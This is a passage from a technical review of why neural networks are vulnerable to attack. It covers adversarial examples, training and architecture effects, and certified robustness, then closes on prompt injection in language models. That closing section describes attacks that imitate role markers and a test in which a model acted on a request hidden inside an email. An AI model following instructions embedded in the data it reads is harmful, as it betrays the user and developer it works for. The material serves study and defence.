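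$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f,x+\delta,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i,x+\delta,y\big).$$

With a max-norm budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD (99.6%), but it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Its perturbations also contained almost nothing that another network could learn from. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them, accuracy on normal test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

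Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile cues. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands max-norm attacks of up to 0.9. But a deep network trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost all test images under attacks limited to 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The vulnerability again came from memorising wrong labels, so a network can be vulnerable even when the data contains no non-robust features.

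Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but argue that fixing the quirks of individual networks will not remove the weakness as long as networks rely on fragile features. Nakkiran's perturbations did not fool new networks, which Ilyas and colleagues take as support for the idea that shared features explain why adversarial examples transfer.

### Are non-robust features real?

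A pattern such as a backdoor trigger can help a network classify images without reflecting anything meaningful in them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether non-robust features are useful for other kinds of learning. They built robust and non-robust image sets as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on them without labels. One method trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, another to fill in missing patches, and a third to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on the original images.

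On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary classification with the non-robust set reached 65% of the accuracy achieved with the original images. With the image-matching method, the non-robust set reached only 7%, while the robust set reached 78%. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across all four methods was 31% for the non-robust set and 79% for the robust set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

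This is a good reason not to think of these features as hidden facts about dogs and cats. But it does not refute the explanation of adversarial examples, because an attacker only needs features that the classifier uses.

Their other, more damaging objection is that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. They used AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than PGD alone, to test networks trained on the supposedly robust images. At a max-norm budget of 4/255, one such network had a robust accuracy of only 12.4%, and one trained by image matching had 0.23%.

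Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation for that gap. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. The copies should respond to a perturbation that changes a feature of the data, but not to one that exploits a quirk of a single network. They compared the shift each perturbation caused in the copies' average output with the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes. If an attack counts as exploiting a quirk when the shift is less than a tenth of that difference, quirks account for 64% of successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

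They then attacked a network trained on the robust images. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. But fewer than 10% of the successful attacks exploited quirks, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again, from images that were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues argue that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, and that how a network processes an image determines which features it uses.

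If so, fragility depends on both the data and the training method, and nobody can simply filter it out of a data set. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that networks learn fragile cues that are useful on new images, and that attackers exploit them. The 0.2% figure does not mean these cues explain almost all vulnerability at the usual budget. PGD tends to use them when the budget is large enough, but Nakkiran's attack succeeded at the same budget without them, so a network that used no fragile cues might still be vulnerable.

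### Texture, background and fine detail

People who blame biased data often mean more visible patterns. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network may learn that grass means "cow" and fail on a cow at the beach. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains that such shortcuts raise accuracy while conditions stay the same and can fail when conditions change. But a misleading cue is not necessarily fragile, since a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the grass plainly visible. Reliance on grass leads to adversarial examples only if the network detects grass in a way that a small perturbation can disrupt.

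Reliance on texture raises the same issue. Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised a test that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses their measure:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

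where the two numbers count the images that the network classifies by shape and by texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still relied mostly on texture, while networks that also learned from language relied more on shape.

The shape bias measure leaves out images that the network assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. A network that classified three images by shape, one by texture and 96 as something else would have a shape bias of 75%. The test images can also be misleading. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the borrowed texture sometimes includes outlines of the object it came from. Even without these problems, a low shape bias would be weak evidence of adversarial vulnerability, because replacing fur with elephant skin changes an image far more than an adversarial perturbation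 does.

Fine detail is more closely related to small perturbations. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Both were right on 66.1% of them. Only the ordinary network was right on another 10.0%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.3%. Filtering out fine detail cut the ordinary network's accuracy on the 10.0% from 100% to 23.7%. On the 4.3%, a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%. Fine detail therefore seems to help the ordinary network with some photographs and mislead it on others.

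Both changes may be partly a selection effect, because Zhang and colleagues chose the photographs by the ordinary network's original answers, and almost any alteration would change some of those answers. Two networks trained in the same way would also disagree on some photographs. When the researchers transferred fine detail from misleading photographs to others, the network repeated the original mistake only 0.17% of the time, so fine detail did not mislead it by itself. Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs corrected about a third of the mistakes, but the robust network then had the advantage on a similar number of other photographs. The errors seem to depend on how fine detail lines up with the rest of the image.

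### Unequal robustness

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes or groups of people. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarially trained networks had uneven accuracy and robustness across classes. One attempt to correct this gave some classes more weight during training, but it lowered overall performance.

The classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues suggests how this can happen even with correct labels and equal amounts of data. Suppose the strong cue is right for 95% of one group and 80% of another, and the weak cues are the same for both. An ordinary classifier that averages the weak cues is over 99% accurate for each group, and an attacker can defeat it equally easily for both. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong cue, so its accuracy, with or without an attack, is 95% for the first group and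 80% for the second. Both groups gain robustness, but the second gains less and loses more clean accuracy.

Unusual examples create a similar conflict. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that memorising rare but valid examples makes models fairer and more accurate but less robust. If members of a small group are unusual in this way, discouraging memorisation may harm them most. Sanyal and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training fails to learn some unusual, correctly labelled images. These results concern classes and individual images, so they do not show how large the gap is between social groups.

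### The same pictures with different pixel values

Robustness can also change when the objects, labels and training method all stay the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give a simple example with inputs spread evenly over a cube, so that each of $d$ numbers lies between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether the first number exceeds $\tfrac12$, an attacker with max-norm budget $\varepsilon$ can change the answer only for inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. At 8/255, that is about 6% of them. If the label depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds $d/2$, the share is at least

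$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 92% for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. A reversible transformation can turn one problem into the other, and a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy on both.

To test this on real images, Ding and colleagues pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/s}.$$

At $s=2$ the image does not change, and at $s=8$ a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, so the pictures look harsher but remain recognisable. From $s=2$ to $s=8$, the clean accuracy of ordinary training fell from 95.0% to 93.3%, while the robust accuracy of adversarial training rose from 43.2% to 78.1%. Blurring MNIST lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1% at the strongest setting, while the clean accuracy of ordinary training stayed at about 99%. In each case, the researchers trained and tested on the same version of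 the images.

Robust accuracy hardly changed when attacks could push pixels beyond the range of 0 to 1, which ruled out the explanation that pixels near those limits leave the attacker less room. Greater distance between the classes did not fully explain the effect either, because versions of MNIST with the same distance still differed in robustness.

They also compared a collection of clothing pictures with a version that showed only the edges of each item. Networks given ordinary training were more accurate on the full pictures (92.7%) than on the edges (88.3%), but adversarially trained networks were much more robust on the edges (86.6%) than on the full pictures (65.3%). The loss of texture may not explain this gain in robustness, because the edge pictures also contain only black and white pixels, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that this alone could make a large difference. Even changes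 in brightness, such as those between cameras or lighting conditions, altered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, while ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same. A training method's robustness on one collection of photographs may therefore be a poor guide to its robustness on another, even when both show the same objects.

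## Architectures and training methods chosen for accuracy

Designers usually choose a neural network's components to raise accuracy on clean inputs or speed up training. Oseni and colleagues blamed design for adversarial vulnerability without testing the claim. Researchers can test it by swapping one component at a time, retraining the network and attacking both versions.

### Normalisation and activation functions

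Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network while it trains. For each neuron, it takes the values $h_i$ produced by the current batch of training images, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde h_i=\gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta .$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Developers like the method because it makes training faster and less sensitive to the choice of settings. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that it also destroys information, because it removes the mean and spread of the signals and makes an image's representation depend on which other images share its batch. As a result, they argue, the network does not preserve the distances between inputs, and clear examples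 become harder to tell from ambiguous ones.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under a max-norm PGD attack from 27.1% to 10%. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) found the same pattern in other networks. The figures below are for PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.25.

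| Network and images | Clean accuracy without / with batch normalisation | Robust accuracy without / with |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 71.6% / 73.4% | 15.6% / 6.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.6% / 76.5% | 28.0% / 19.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% / 93.7% | 34.0% / 28.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% / 95.6% | 29.2% / 9.2% |

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) suggests that batch normalisation also makes networks vulnerable because a trained network normalises new inputs with averages stored during training, which attacked inputs no longer fit. But Benz and colleagues also tested layer and group normalisation, which work on each image separately and need no stored averages. With these, the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was 7.2% and 6.4%, both lower than with batch normalisation. So neither the mixing of images within a batch nor the stored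 averages can fully explain the vulnerability.

Benz and colleagues conclude that normalisation helps networks learn non-robust features. In their experiments, networks without it had difficulty learning from images that contained mainly such features. On this account, normalisation makes networks more vulnerable by helping them use fragile cues in the data. It had little effect on robustness under adversarial training, which already discourages the use of those cues. Removing normalisation does not make a network robust. With a max-norm budget of only 1/255, VGG16 on ImageNet had a robust accuracy of 1.8% without batch normalisation and 0.6% with it.

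The slope of ReLU, a popular activation function, jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, suspected that this jump weakens adversarial training, which uses gradients twice, first to construct the attack and then to update the weights. To separate the two effects, they always used ReLU to compute the network's outputs, but in chosen steps of training they replaced its slope with that of a smooth approximation:

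$$f(x)=\frac1\alpha\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad \alpha=10 .$$

On ImageNet, with a max-norm budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 33.0% when neither the attack nor the weight updates used the smooth slope. Accuracy rose to 34.5% when only the attack used it, 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and 36.9% when both did. All four networks have the same architecture, including ReLU, so the gain comes entirely from better training.

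Replacing ReLU altogether helped more, raising robust accuracy to 38.7% with the smooth approximation above and to 42.3% with SiLU, another smooth function. Clean accuracy stayed about the same. Smooth functions also give the attacker more accurate gradients, so a weaker attack is unlikely to explain the gain. The size of the gain depends on the training method. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 with a different form of adversarial training, and switching to SiLU raised robust accuracy from 30.6% to 34.1%.

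### Shift invariance

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and many such networks then average the results over the whole image. An object therefore tends to get the same label wherever it appears. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show that this useful property can bring the decision boundary closer to the images. One class consists of a single image, a white dot on a grey background, and the other of the same image with a black dot. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is $-1$, the two images are 2 apart in Euclidean distance. A linear classifier can put its boundary halfway, at a distance of 1 from each.

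Now require the classifier to give the same answer wherever the dot is, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the other. If the weights $w$ have length 1 and the image has $d$ pixels, the average score of image $x$ over all its shifted versions is

$$\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

The pixels sum to 1 for the white dot and to $-1$ for the black one, and the weights can sum to at most $\sqrt d$. The average scores of the two classes therefore differ by at most $2/\sqrt d$, so the boundary is at most $1/\sqrt d$ from some shifted version of the image, or 1/28 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Total brightness is the only cue that stays the same under every shift, and an attacker can cancel the white dot's contribution to it by darkening every pixel by 1/784.

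Trained convolutional networks roughly matched this calculation, but fooling fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every position, took perturbations with a length close to 1. To vary shift invariance alone, Singla and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with the same number and size of filters but different amounts of padding around the image. The network without padding was equivalent to a fully connected one and kept its answer after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to adversarial perturbations.

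The evidence from large networks is weaker. AlexNet is less shift-invariant than later ImageNet networks and also more robust, but it differs from them in many other ways. The effect of shift invariance also depends on the data, and it can even improve robustness. When the two classes consisted of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, with 50 examples per class, the average perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network had a length of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. With random signals at right angles to each other, the average was 0.033 for the convolutional network and 0.113 for the fully connected one. Shifting a wave gives only a mixture of the same sine and cosine, whereas the shifted versions of a random signal spread through the whole space and leave less room between the classes.

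### Depth, width and transformers

Larger networks can fit the altered images used in adversarial training more easily, but they can also magnify perturbations more. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, derive a bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights:

$$L\le\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

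Here $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width, and usually with depth because each layer adds a factor.

To find the best compromise, they adversarially trained 125 versions of a WideResNet, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network has three stages, and each stage had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks of layers. Among versions with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points. The best version had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its first, second and third stages. The standard design, with 5 blocks in each stage, had twice as many parameters and ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it, but removing it lowered robust accuracy by two points.

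The Lipschitz bound explains only part of this, because narrowing the first stage reduced the magnification within that stage but not in the whole network. Still, a short last stage seems to help more generally, since *RobArch* (2023) reports that it also improved robustness in networks with four stages.

Peng and colleagues looked for a rule that applies to any number of stages. They divided width by depth for every stage except the last and averaged the results. ResNet-50, with widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6, has a ratio of 32. The most robust networks were deeper and narrower, with ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Using such ratios along with smooth activation functions and other changes raised robust accuracy by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet. Some design rules do not hold across data sets. Earlier research found that squeeze-and-excitation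 blocks, which adjust the strength of each channel, reduced robustness on CIFAR-10, but Peng and colleagues found that they increased it on ImageNet. They attribute the conflict to one setting of the blocks.

Transformers differ from convolutional networks more fundamentally, because they use attention to combine information from distant parts of an image. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared a transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar size. Both had about 77% clean accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training, and AutoAttack reduced both to 0% at a max-norm budget of 4/255. Early comparisons had suggested that attention made transformers more robust, but Bai, Mei and colleagues point out that those studies compared large transformers with much smaller convolutional networks and trained the two differently.

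After adversarial training, the transformer had a robust accuracy of 35.5% and the ResNet-50 had 26.4%. The transformer used a smooth activation function called GELU, while the ResNet-50 used ReLU. With GELU, the ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%. A change in training removed the ResNet-50's disadvantage against another attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. After ordinary training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and the ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. When the researchers trained the ResNet-50 with two of the image alterations used to train the transformer, its accuracy rose to 52.4%.

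Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 0% to 26.4%, and the better activation function added another nine points. Without adversarial training, neither of two very different architectures had any robustness at that budget.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a transformer reached a record 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 71.07% for the best earlier convolutional network. Most of the improvement came from a larger model and five times as much training. A smaller transformer, with a third as many parameters as a large WideResNet and trained for the same number of rounds, scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet.

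The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, greatly affected the transformer's clean accuracy but hardly changed the WideResNet's. The transformer reached 75.1% with the optimiser normally used for WideResNets and 94.4% with a newer one, Lion. Using the older optimiser for both models would have made the transformer look like a poor architecture.

### Networks with random weights

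All the comparisons so far involve trained networks, so they mix the effects of architecture and training. Theorems about networks with random weights remove training altogether. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved in 2020 that, in random fully connected ReLU networks whose layers become narrower, a typical input $x$ with $d$ numbers lies within a distance of about

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

of an input that gets the opposite answer. Later researchers removed the condition on width. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer. With probability at least 95%, a single step along the gradient is enough to change the answer. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt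 d$ is about 55, so the step is about 2% of the length of the input if we ignore constants.

The main argument is short. Let $H(x)$ be the network's output, whose sign gives the class. With high probability, three things are true for some constants $a$ and $C$:

- The output is small, with $|H(x)|\le a$.
- The gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

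The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least $2C/3$ throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The distance $2a/C$ does not grow with the number of inputs, whereas the length of a typical input grows like $\sqrt d$.

This sensitivity exists before the network has seen any data, so wrong labels or biased cues can't cause it. But it also gives little reason to blame a particular architecture. A random linear classifier is sensitive at about the same distance, as Daniely and Mehalel point out, and so are random fully connected and convolutional networks. The altered inputs also aren't adversarial examples in the full sense, because a random network's original answers are no better than guesses. Training might remove the sensitivity,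 which would make it irrelevant to the networks people use.

### What gradient descent leaves in place

In some cases, training provably does not remove vulnerability to adversarial inputs, because its implicit bias favours fragile solutions. In 2022, Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs nearly at right angles to one another. Training that continues indefinitely favours networks with a large margin, meaning that their outputs on the training examples are large relative to their weights. Such a margin does not guarantee robustness, because an output can be large even if the decision boundary is close to the input. The researchers proved that every network that training might converge to is vulnerable to small perturbations of its training examples, although robust networks that fit the same examples exist. In 2023, Spencer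 Frei and colleagues proved a similar result for data that form well-separated clusters, where the trained networks are also accurate on new inputs.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a case in which the reason is easy to see. Their network has $m$ hidden neurons:

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x).$$

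The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Each entry of $w_i$ starts as a random number with variance $1/d$, and training adjusts it. All the data lie in a flat subspace $P$ that has $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the input space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room.

Gradient descent changes each $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs:

$$\Delta w_i=\sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Every $x_j$ lies in $P$, so every update does too, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its random starting value throughout training. It has no effect on the training loss or test accuracy, because $\hat w_i^\top x=0$ for every input in $P$.

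An attacker, however, can move the input out of $P$. In those directions, the gradient of the output is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the $k$ neurons that are active for the input. Each $\hat w_i$ has a squared length of about $\ell/d$, and the squared lengths of independent random vectors roughly add up, so the gradient has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac km\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}} .$$

In MNIST, 153 directions account for 95% of the variation among the 784 pixels. If the images lay exactly in those directions, $\ell$ would be $784 - 153 = 631$, and with half the neurons active the gradient would have a length of about 0.63. A change of length 5 should then be enough to flip the answer for an image with an output of 3. By comparison, an image whose pixel values are about 1 in size has a length of about 28.

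That estimate assumes the gradient stays the same along the way, but neurons can switch on or off. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that there is one direction in which a small enough change flips the answer for any input in $P$, with only the length depending on the input. Their proof requires

$$\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d),$$

which in the MNIST example allows no more than three hidden neurons. They regard this as a limitation of the proof technique, and saw the same behaviour in experiments with deeper networks.

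In this setting, a network of the same shape with every $\hat w_i$ equal to zero would give the same answers on the data and be unaffected by perturbations at right angles to $P$. Gradient descent does not push $\hat w_i$ toward zero, because doing so would not lower the loss. Starting with smaller random weights brings the network closer to the robust one. So does weight decay, which multiplies $\hat w_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Weight decay can be slow, however. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0001, it would take about 370,000 steps to shrink $\hat w_i$ by a factor of 40, the reduction needed in the MNIST example according to Melamed and colleagues' analysis.

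In tests on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights meant that unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but attacks confined to the data subspace remained almost as easy. Random weights left over from initialization therefore explain only part of the vulnerability. Real images also do not lie exactly in a subspace, so training adjusts the weights somewhat in other directions.

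Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the training method more radically. They trained a fully connected network one layer at a time, and rewarded each layer for keeping images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. The resulting networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack than one trained in the usual way. However, they were tested only against FGSM and random noise, on MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, and a stronger attack might remove much of the advantage.

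### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A designer can instead choose an architecture that limits the effect of small perturbations whatever the training finds. Let $s(x)$ be the network's list of class scores, with Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the list by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The lead of the correct class $y$ over another class shrinks fastest when the two scores move towards each other by equal amounts, and it then shrinks by $\sqrt2$ times the distance the list has moved. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

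$$\|\delta\|<\frac{s_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}s_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $L$ is 1 and the lead is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.71 can succeed, whatever attack produces it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which this guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike accuracy measured with attacks.

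The guarantee is useful only if the known bound on $L$ is small. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews methods that limit the constant, such as penalising or clipping large weights and using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. If no layer has a constant above 1, a network that only applies its layers in sequence doesn't either, however deep it is. This gives some support to the claim that design is at fault, because standard architectures have no such limit.

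However, limiting the Lipschitz constant also makes it harder for the scores to separate the classes. At the extreme, a network with a constant of zero gives every image the same scores and is useless. On CIFAR-10, a max-norm change of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. With $L=1$, an image's highest score must exceed the next highest by about 2.5 for the guarantee to cover every such change. For two images from different classes to both have this guarantee, they must be at least 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance.

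The accuracy lost by guaranteeing robustness depends partly on the data. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, for example, the limit on robust accuracy also applies to certified accuracy. The rest of the loss depends on the network's capacity. By the law of robustness, fitting noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant takes many more parameters than fitting them without that constraint. Huang and colleagues observed a related trade-off in networks without guarantees. Cutting one of their best designs to a quarter of its width made its outputs much less sensitive to perturbations, but its clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 80.6% and its accuracy under PGD from 55.0% to 50.9%.

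## Security left out of the design: instructions and data in one channel

Security engineers look for the fault in the specification, before anyone has chosen a component. Ordinary training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that produced the training examples, and the method assumes that future inputs will come from it too. An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from $D$. Inputs that almost never occur under $D$ add almost nothing to the average, so a network can meet its specification nearly perfectly and still fail on all of those inputs. On this view, models fail under attack because their specification does not account for an attacker.

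Evidence from image classifiers partly supports this. Adversarial training in effect adds a threat model to the training objective, and it makes networks much more robust without changing their architecture. But they are still much less accurate on adversarial inputs than on clean ones, so the lack of a threat model seems to explain only part of the weakness.

Ordinary training also leaves out two older security principles. Least privilege means that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. Separation of code from data means that a computer never executes material it should only process. These principles matter little for an image classifier, because its whole input is data and its only output is a label. Language models read instructions and increasingly act on them, which makes both principles very important.

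### How three kinds of text become one sequence

An assistant built on a language model usually receives text from several parties. The developer writes a system message with general rules, the user makes a request, and tools return web pages, emails or files that strangers may have written. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and whose it is. The model looks up a vector for each token and computes

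$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n),$$

the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. The word "forward" gets the same vector in the developer's rules as in a stranger's email. To tell the two apart, the model has to rely on context, including the markers.

Models respond to those markers only because of training. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers deliberately train models to give some roles priority, and ordinary conversation logs reinforce this because the replies in them almost always follow the system message. A role marker only changes the probabilities of the next token, whereas a processor that marks a region of memory as non-executable blocks any code stored there from running. *When Context Gets Root* also describes attacks that imitate the markers to make text from a tool appear to come from a role with more authority.

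In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the material a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. A model can also mistake data for instructions when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) told a small model to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email asked its recipient to send a confirmation, and the model issued the command to send it.

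An injected instruction, like an adversarial perturbation, does not change the right answer, since the user still wants a summary. But there is no perturbation budget, so the sender can write anything in the email, and the instruction may be visible to anyone who reads it. Explaining this attack therefore does not require an account of why tiny changes to pixels matter.

### Measuring the separation

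Zverev and colleagues treat a model as a function $g(s,d)$ of an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. They add a short extra request $x$, called a probe, to one or the other and compare the outputs:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\ g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal D$ measures the difference between two output distributions. A model that treats the probe the same way wherever it appears scores zero.

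Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by chance. In one case, the task is to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

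$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}=\frac{\text{cases answered in the instruction but not in the data}}{\text{cases answered in the instruction}} .$$

A second score, utility, is the share of probes that the model answers when they are part of the instruction. The test has 9,160 cases, with the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message.

| Model | Plain prompt: separation / utility | Best prompt found by hand | After fine-tuning |
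|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

The plain-prompt scores are somewhat unfair, as Zverev and colleagues acknowledge, because developers train these models to follow requests in user messages. The better prompts specified explicitly which part was data. With these, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, though it had helped to write the test. It still answered more than 400 probes that it had been instructed to treat as data.

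Fine-tuning produces high separation scores but poor utility. The separation score counts only the probes that worked as instructions, so a model that follows very few instructions can still score highly. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered only about one in six of the probes it was supposed to answer.

More capable models in the same family often separated instructions from data less well. Zverev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model struggles to do two tasks at once and leaves the probe unanswered, while a stronger one does both. If so, greater capability alone will not fix the problem. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and harmless probes, such as questions about crows, do not measure how well a model resists an attacker.

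### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem. A website might paste a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the language of many databases, so a visitor who typed SQL could issue commands. Parameterised queries solved this by having the website fix the command's structure in advance and leave a blank for the visitor's text, which the database never interprets as a command.

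In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training models to prefer real instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the technology does not inherently have. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special access that can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. He advises developers to assume that this can always happen, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

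The premise describes standard models well, but it does not prove that the problem is permanent. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple classifier, applied to the internal activations of ordinary models, could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers. These models therefore do represent the distinction, but nothing forces their later layers to use it.

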